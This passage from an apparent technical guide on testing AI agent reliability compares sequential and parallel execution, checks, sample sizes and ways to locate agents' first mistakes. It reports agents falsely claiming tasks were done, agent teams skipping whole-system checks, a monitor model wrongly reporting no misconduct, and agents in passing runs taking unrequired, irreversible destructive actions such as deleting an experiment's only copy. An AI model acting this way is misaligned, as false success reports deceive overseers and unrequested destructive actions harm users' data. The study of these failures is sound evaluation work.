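- An agent that receives a notice correctly works out which of its actions the change affects.

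The second assumption fails if a person changes the cluster by hand, because CoAgent does not detect the change. The third depends on the model, and it failed for the five misjudged notices. If B's canary had been taking real traffic before the correction, some users would already have used the wrong version.

### When dividing a task helps

A parallel run without conflicts is as good as a sequential one, but dividing the work may still be a mistake. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing the work helps by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total token budget. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team,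 a coordinator divides the work and checks the results. In the third kind, the agents debate with one another. In the fourth, they have a coordinator but can also message each other directly.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
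| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The financial tasks are easy to divide because one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. PlanCraft tasks are sequential, so to make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

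Because the total budget is equal, each agent in a team gets only a share of the tokens and spends part of it on messages. A company willing to pay for more tokens might see a smaller drop in success on sequential tasks. The results don't measure speed.

The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually brought no improvement. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which reports the same fitted model, recommends treating this threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law. All the language models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models pass 45% on many more tasks, which weakens the case for using teams to raise accuracy.

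### How to read the 17.2 and the 4.4

Kim and colleagues also give a widely quoted measure of how errors spread, called error amplification. A single agent scores 1, independent teams score 17.2, and teams with a coordinator score 4.4. They attribute the lower figure for coordinated teams to the coordinator, which checks each agent's work before using it.

Kim and colleagues estimated these numbers from the logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The numbers do not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. By the researchers' count, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

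The two factors appear in the enlarged version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. An earlier version covered 180 combinations and four benchmarks. In the enlarged version's regression, neither error amplification (*p* = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (*p* = 0.332) significantly predicts success. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate is significant (*p* = 0.022), which suggests that amplified errors do more harm where one agent would have done well, but this result does not survive the study's correction for testing many predictors at once.

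Kim and colleagues' regression could not easily separate error amplification from other differences between the arrangements, because it used one amplification figure for each arrangement on every benchmark, which left only five values. The table of success rates gives better evidence that a coordinator's checks reduce failures, since coordinated teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks.

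### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A coordinator helps only if someone checks the combined work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that teams often skip this check. They asked a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both.

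With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two other Claude models. Part of the gap may reflect a different tradeoff between safety and cost.

The logs also show less checking by teams, which may have contributed to their lower scores. With Mythos Preview, the team of nine was less likely than the single agent to run the finished software on real data. Teams were also less likely to notice the missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did. Each programmer kept to an assigned part, much as Agent A dismissed the canary because it lay outside its task. Across all five models, the single agent's average lead was 24 points, and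 it fell to 4 after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. They did not assign those behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that the lack of checking caused the gap.

The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the average gap, which was not statistically significant. All the models were from Anthropic.

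Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and have one programmer check the finished software, with authority to change anyone's files. On the sepsis task, teams organised this way did better on average than a single agent. On the recommender, they closed about two-thirds of the gap.

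If three agents each made and checked one of the copies A6 to A8, the harness or one named agent would still have to check the whole folder and the public link. A single reviewer can also become overloaded. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the model Argon had to look for misconduct in the logs of sixteen teammates, and it wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs. Two other models, Astra and Sol, read all sixteen logs every time.

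### Several teams on the same task

Agents can also work in parallel without dividing the task. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested M1-Parallel, in which several teams of agents attempt the same question independently. Each team still works step by step and looks at each result before continuing. The method therefore suits tasks where every action depends on the last, so there are no independent calls to run in parallel.

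The experiments used 165 questions from GAIA and GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. The system can stop as soon as one team answers, or it can collect the answers and have a model choose among them after reading each team's log.

| Method | Speed compared with one team | Cost compared with one team | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, first answer wins | 1.6 to 1.8× | 1.7 to 1.8× | about the same |
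| Five teams, first answer wins | 1.8 to 2.2× | 2.2 to 2.6× | about the same |
| Three teams, a model chooses | usually slower | 2.5 to 3.4× | about 9 more |

Taking the first answer saves time because some plans are much shorter than others, but the fastest team is no more likely to be right. Collecting all the answers solved about 5% more of the questions, a small gain for roughly three times the cost. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success and attempts failed independently, at least one of three would be right 78% of the time. The much smaller gain suggests that the teams tended to fail on the same questions, or that the model often chose the wrong answer. Asking the teams for different plans worked no better than letting each make its own.

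This kind of redundancy is safe for answering questions because the teams mostly read data. When the task involves writes, several runs would repeat actions such as sending the release emails, and stopping the slower teams partway could leave half-finished changes behind. Each team therefore needs its own copy of the data. The harness can then test the finished copies, keep one and discard the others. This avoids the main weakness of separate copies, which is having to merge them, but any action that affects the outside world still has to wait until the harness has chosen a copy.

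## Comparing the two ways of execution in a fair test

Sequential execution usually includes checks and parallel dispatch usually doesn't, so a test that compares only these two setups can't show whether the order or the checks made the difference. The Gaia2 comparison of single and parallel calls avoided this problem by varying only the order, but it had no version with added checks. Separating the two effects requires four versions, or arms, of the same agent: sequential with checks, sequential without checks, parallel with checks, and parallel without checks.

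### Four arms

For the release task, the earlier formulas and timings predict these results, assuming a per-step reliability of 0.99 and checks on the six writes:

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 90.4% success, 50 s | 95.2% success, 62 s |
| Parallel within each level | 90.4% success, 25 s | 95.2% success, 33 s |

When the two usual packages are compared, the sequential agent succeeds 4.8 points more often than the parallel agent and takes 37 seconds longer. The other two arms show that the whole gain comes from the checks. Without those arms, a tester might credit the gain to working one action at a time and conclude that it is worth the wait.

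In practice, checks can help more in one order than in the other. If the parallel arm sends dependent actions together, its checks may reveal the missing folder only after the emails have been sent. To measure this interaction, the tester calculates how much the checks improve results in each order and subtracts one figure from the other.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used a factorial design to find out why an agent was good at translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. The researchers tested all eight combinations of three components, each switched on or off: a translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search.

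*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) shows why a test should separate the effect of checks from the effect of working in steps. Agents produced designs in engineering software, either in a single attempt or in a loop with checks. After a single attempt they nearly always reported "done", but only 64% of those reports were right. With the loop, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of silent failures fell from 21% to 3%. An earlier pilot had suggested that the improvement came from working in repeated steps, but the full study attributes it to the check enforced when the agent says it has finished.

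In the unchecked arms, the harness tests no postconditions, but the agent may still look at results on its own initiative. Forbidding this would make the unchecked agent worse than any agent people really use. Both checked arms should run the same checking code, and all four arms should follow the same dependency graph.

### What to hold fixed

Every arm of the test needs the same model version, tasks, tools, instructions and token limit, with the tokens spent on checks counting towards the limit. Every arm must also handle the agent's history in the same way. *VReAct* (2026), which describes a planned test of verification, points out that testing a system with changes to both its memory and its checks measures only their combined effect. It also calls for models of several strengths, because the checks that catch strong models' errors differ from those that catch weak models' errors.

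Each run should start from a fresh copy of the data and an empty memory. It's best to alternate between arms so that a slow hour at the model provider affects them all equally.

The tester then plants the same faults in every arm. A fault on "the fifth call" would hit different actions in different arms, so Li attaches each fault to a call with a particular tool and arguments. For the release task, a useful set would be:

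| Planted fault | What the agent sees | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A5 fails visibly | an error | nothing |
| A5 fails silently | "created" | the record exists but the folder doesn't |
| A7 writes an empty file | success | the second file has no contents |
| A10 loses its reply | a timeout | every customer has the email |
| None | success | everything worked |

The last row is necessary for measuring false alarms and the time that checks add when nothing is wrong.

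Planting faults measures how well an arm handles a failure, but not how often the failure occurs. Suppose A5 fails silently in 2% of real releases, and checks lead to recovery in 86% of those. The checks would then add only 1.7 points to the success rate on real releases, even if the difference in the test is large.

### Grading and measures

Fixed code should grade the final state and a log of every effect, as Li did, because the test also covers the agent's report.

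The grader should not simply reuse the checks from the checked arms, because it would then miss any error those checks miss. Complete logs also make it possible to regrade attempts if the grader proves faulty. *Done Is Not Correct* describes finding partway through the study that its grader was too lenient and that the agents' loop had a loophole, then tightening both and regrading every stored attempt.

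| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task success | share of runs whose final state meets every requirement |
| Exactly-once success | share of runs that succeed without any required effect happening more than once, even temporarily |
| Silent-failure rate | share of runs that end in a wrong state with no error message to reveal it |
| False reports of success | among runs the agent reports as complete, the share where the task failed or a duplicate remains |
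| Time | seconds from the request to the end of the run |
| Cost | total spending on models, tools and checks, divided by the number of successful runs |
| Success in all of *k* runs | chance that the agent completes the same task *k* times out of *k* |

Silent failures and false reports overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent that sees an error and still reports success has made a false report about a visible failure. If an agent can't tell whether its emails went out and says so, it has made no false report, even if the emails failed to send.

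Step counts are a poor substitute for measured time. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate several screens at once, counts only the longest worker's steps in each round. If three workers take 4, 6 and 9 steps, the round counts as 9. This is useful because it doesn't depend on server speed, but it leaves out the time the planning model spends dividing up the work and combining the results.

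### How many runs are enough

Suppose one arm succeeds 90% of the time and another 95%. A small test could easily miss the difference or find one where none exists. The usual standards allow a 5% chance of a false finding (the significance level) and require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For two success rates *p<sub>1</sub>* and *p<sub>2</sub>*, the number of runs needed in each arm is approximately:

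*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p<sub>1</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>1</sub>*) + *p<sub>2</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>2</sub>*)] / (*p<sub>1</sub>* − *p<sub>2</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two standards. For 90% and 95%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per arm. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does the same kind of calculation.

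| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 90% and 92% | about 3,200 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 90% and 98% | about 135 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |

Planting faults makes a test cheaper, because it widens the gap between checked and unchecked arms.

A test with four arms needs about 860 runs in total, the same as a test with two arms of 430. The tester can estimate the effect of checks in each order and average the two results, so about 215 runs per arm are enough to detect an average gain of five points. The four-arm runs also measure the effect of order. Detecting an interaction of five points, meaning that the effect of checks differs by five points between the two orders, takes about 860 runs per arm.

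Pairing can reduce these numbers. The tester runs the same task with the same fault in both arms, then looks only at the pairs where one arm succeeded and the other failed. Let *b* be the share of pairs where only the checked arm succeeded, and *c* the share where only the unchecked arm did. The number of pairs needed is:

*n* = 7.85 × [(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>] / (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>

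If *b* is 6% and *c* is 1%, the difference is still five points, but about 210 pairs are enough. If the checks never spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded, *c* is zero and about 150 pairs are enough. If the two arms fail independently, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed, which is again 430. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which pairing made a comparison several times more powerful.

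Repeating a few tasks many times gives less information than running the same number of different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the effective number of runs is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If 43 tasks run ten times each, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the 430 runs to the equivalent of about 116 independent ones. Treating all 430 as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

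A simple way to test the whole set-up is to compare an arm with itself. If comparisons between two batches of runs from the same arm are statistically significant much more than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the resets, the grader or the statistics.

### Why each task needs several runs

Running each task only once can suggest a large improvement that isn't real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which a new configuration appeared to raise the score on one task by 0.300. When the researchers repeated the runs, both configurations scored 0.800 on that task every time. Across all the tasks, the difference shrank to 0.0035, with a margin of error that included zero.

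*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the first study also found that runs of the same agent diverge within the first few percent of the text they produce.

The most detailed work on this is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's assistant tasks and on τ-bench, where an agent handles airline customers' requests. Each model attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. The results still varied, for reasons such as rounding differences on busy servers.

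One study scored each task's consistency as (2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The average success rate doesn't show how predictably an agent fails. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task completes a given task five times in a row only 59% of the time. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth completes 90% of tasks five times in a row. The second agent is easier to use safely because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. *Key Findings*, the summary page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable when nobody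 reviews the agent's work.

To estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of a task, the tester makes *n* runs, counts *c* successes, and calculates the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but with so few runs this shortcut overestimates the chance on average.

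Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in varying order, a pattern they call "what but not when". The runs in a sequential arm therefore don't all follow the same order. If the dependency graph lacks an arrow between two actions, the agent may happen to take them in the right order in four runs and the wrong one in the fifth. The log should record the order so that the tester can see whether failures go with a particular sequence. To isolate the effect of waiting for results, the tester can also fix the order in advance.

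In another part of the study, tools failed 20% of the time, and most models did nearly as well as they did without the faults. The faults were ones an agent can easily notice, such as timeouts and error responses. The result is good evidence that current agents handle visible failures, but it is little evidence of how they handle silent ones.

The Princeton team also had to exclude 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them. A wrong answer key can make an agent that completed its task correctly appear to have falsely reported success. The models scored considerably higher on the remaining 26 tasks.

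### Finding the first harmful step

Success rates show which arm is better, but improving an arm requires knowing where its failed runs went wrong. With a log and saved copies of the data, a tester can find out in three steps:

1. Test each action's postcondition on the data as it stood just after that action. The first one that fails marks the earliest wrong state.
2. Follow the dependency graph from that state to the fault in the final result. If no path connects them, or the agent repaired the error along the way, look for a later one.
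3. Restore the data and history from just before the suspected step, correct the step and let the agent continue. Do this several times with the correction and several times without it. If the agent succeeds much more often with the correction, the step probably caused the failure.

Several tools automate parts of this. *AgentRx* (2026) tests constraints along a run to find the first critical failure that the agent never resolved. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a system that, like the third step, changes an intermediate state and checks whether the failure disappears.

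The first wrong state isn't always the agent's first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a mistake only if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any solution. When A5 replies "created" without creating a folder, the agent's next copy is reasonable on that evidence, so the agent may have made no mistake under this definition. A tester should therefore record the first wrong state and the first wrong decision separately.

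Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also record when a run was past saving, meaning only that the agent never recovered after that point, and when the first sign of trouble appeared. They studied 1,794 runs of coding agents in a terminal, 1,184 of which failed. In the median failed run, the decisive error came at step 7, the run was past saving at about step 12, and the first sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without any message at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error appeared until step 23.

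A run can reach the right final state and still include a harmful step. To find such steps, the tester compares the data before and after the run and lists every change the task did not require. The tester also checks the log of effects for emails, payments and changes the agent later reversed, which the comparison can miss.

Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for such actions and found 65 unsafe ones. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that passed, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. They counted between 3 and 14 successful runs with an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge model. A search for suspicious words in the commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

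### Where errors enter long runs

Two studies from autumn 2026 traced errors through long runs in detail. For the larger one, Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 of terminal tasks, 565 of software repairs and 102 of biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and judge models then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type.

After a first mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Noticing made almost no difference to the outcome. In software repairs, agents solved 76% of tasks whether or not they noticed a mistake. In terminal tasks, they solved 18% when they noticed and 16% when they did not. The researchers attribute the higher success rate in software repairs to the feedback from software tests. Good postconditions can provide similar feedback in other tasks.

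In software repairs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Errors passed from step to step would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so the ratio of the two rates doesn't cleanly measure how errors spread. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. But 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, so searching for a first harmful step doesn't suit them.

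The second study, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. Wrong decisions accounted for 42% of the faults and invented facts or results for 26%. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

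The first error comes earlier in some kinds of work than in others. In the terminal runs of Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7, and failed runs had a median length of 24 steps. In software repairs, the median first mistake came at step 14, and failed runs had a median length of 23 steps. Checking only the first few actions would therefore miss many errors.

### How well models find the mistake

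A tester with hundreds of failed runs may want a model to read them. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges. The table shows how often three of them identified the exact step where the first mistake occurred in a failed run.

| Judge | Software repairs | Terminal tasks | Biological data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
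| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The judges did best on the biological analyses, which were much shorter, but they often came close on longer runs too. GPT-5.5 picked a step within three of the correct one in 49% of the software repairs, so a judge can narrow down where a person needs to look.

Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, but still unreliable. In software repairs, GPT-5.5 detected 82% of the failed runs but also flagged more than half of the correct ones. About half the runs in that test had failed. If only one in ten had failed, roughly six of every seven runs it flagged would have been correct.

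The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on runs with marked mistakes. It located the first mistake in a run better than the much larger judges, including in biological analyses, which were not in its training data. The researchers also had Scout choose the best of several finished attempts at each task, which is different from stopping an error midway. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the lead over Gemini amounts to about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%.

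Catching errors during a run is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of each run and judge whether the run was already unrecoverable. The model detected 18% of unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. A judge in the checked arms should therefore receive the requirements as well as the history.

*AgentDebug*, an earlier method first published in 2025, traces a failed run to its root error and gives the agent a correction for its next attempt. This raised task success on ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop by 26% in relative terms, which would turn a 40% success rate into about 50%. Because the agent gets another attempt, a fair test of such a method also needs an arm that retries without the correction, with the same amount of compute.

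### Which controls would have reached the errors

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have detected and acted on the fault in each of their 95 failed runs. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Written task requirements and limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
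| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests of the result | 21% |

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

These figures are a language model's judgments about logs, not results of running the controls. The study included no successful runs, so it can't show how often a control would have spoiled one. That matters most for the judge at the top of the table, because false alarms did so much harm in the earlier experiments with a critic. Hardly any of the runs changed an outside system, so the 43% for checks against the outside world may be a poor guide to agents that mainly make such changes.

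In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. These counts come from a text search of the logs, so they don't depend on the annotation. A tester should record such crashes separately so that they don't count as errors of the arm in which they occur.

### How such tests mislead

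Even with four arms and enough runs, the choice of tasks and faults can decide the result in advance:

- The tasks are too short. With a per-step reliability of 0.99, an unchecked agent completes three actions 97% of the time, so checks can add at most three points.
- The tasks contain only reads. Parallel dispatch then looks safer than it would be for writes.
- Every fault announces itself. The agent can then repair the damage without a check, and the checked arms seem to waste time.
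- The budgets differ. An arm with more tokens may do better because it can keep trying. A limit that is too tight can have the opposite effect, cutting off checked runs before they finish. Running the test at two limits shows whether the ranking depends on the budget.
- The models are old. All seven in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer false assumptions. A better model can reduce the benefit of checking its decisions, but it can't tell from the word "created" that a folder is missing.
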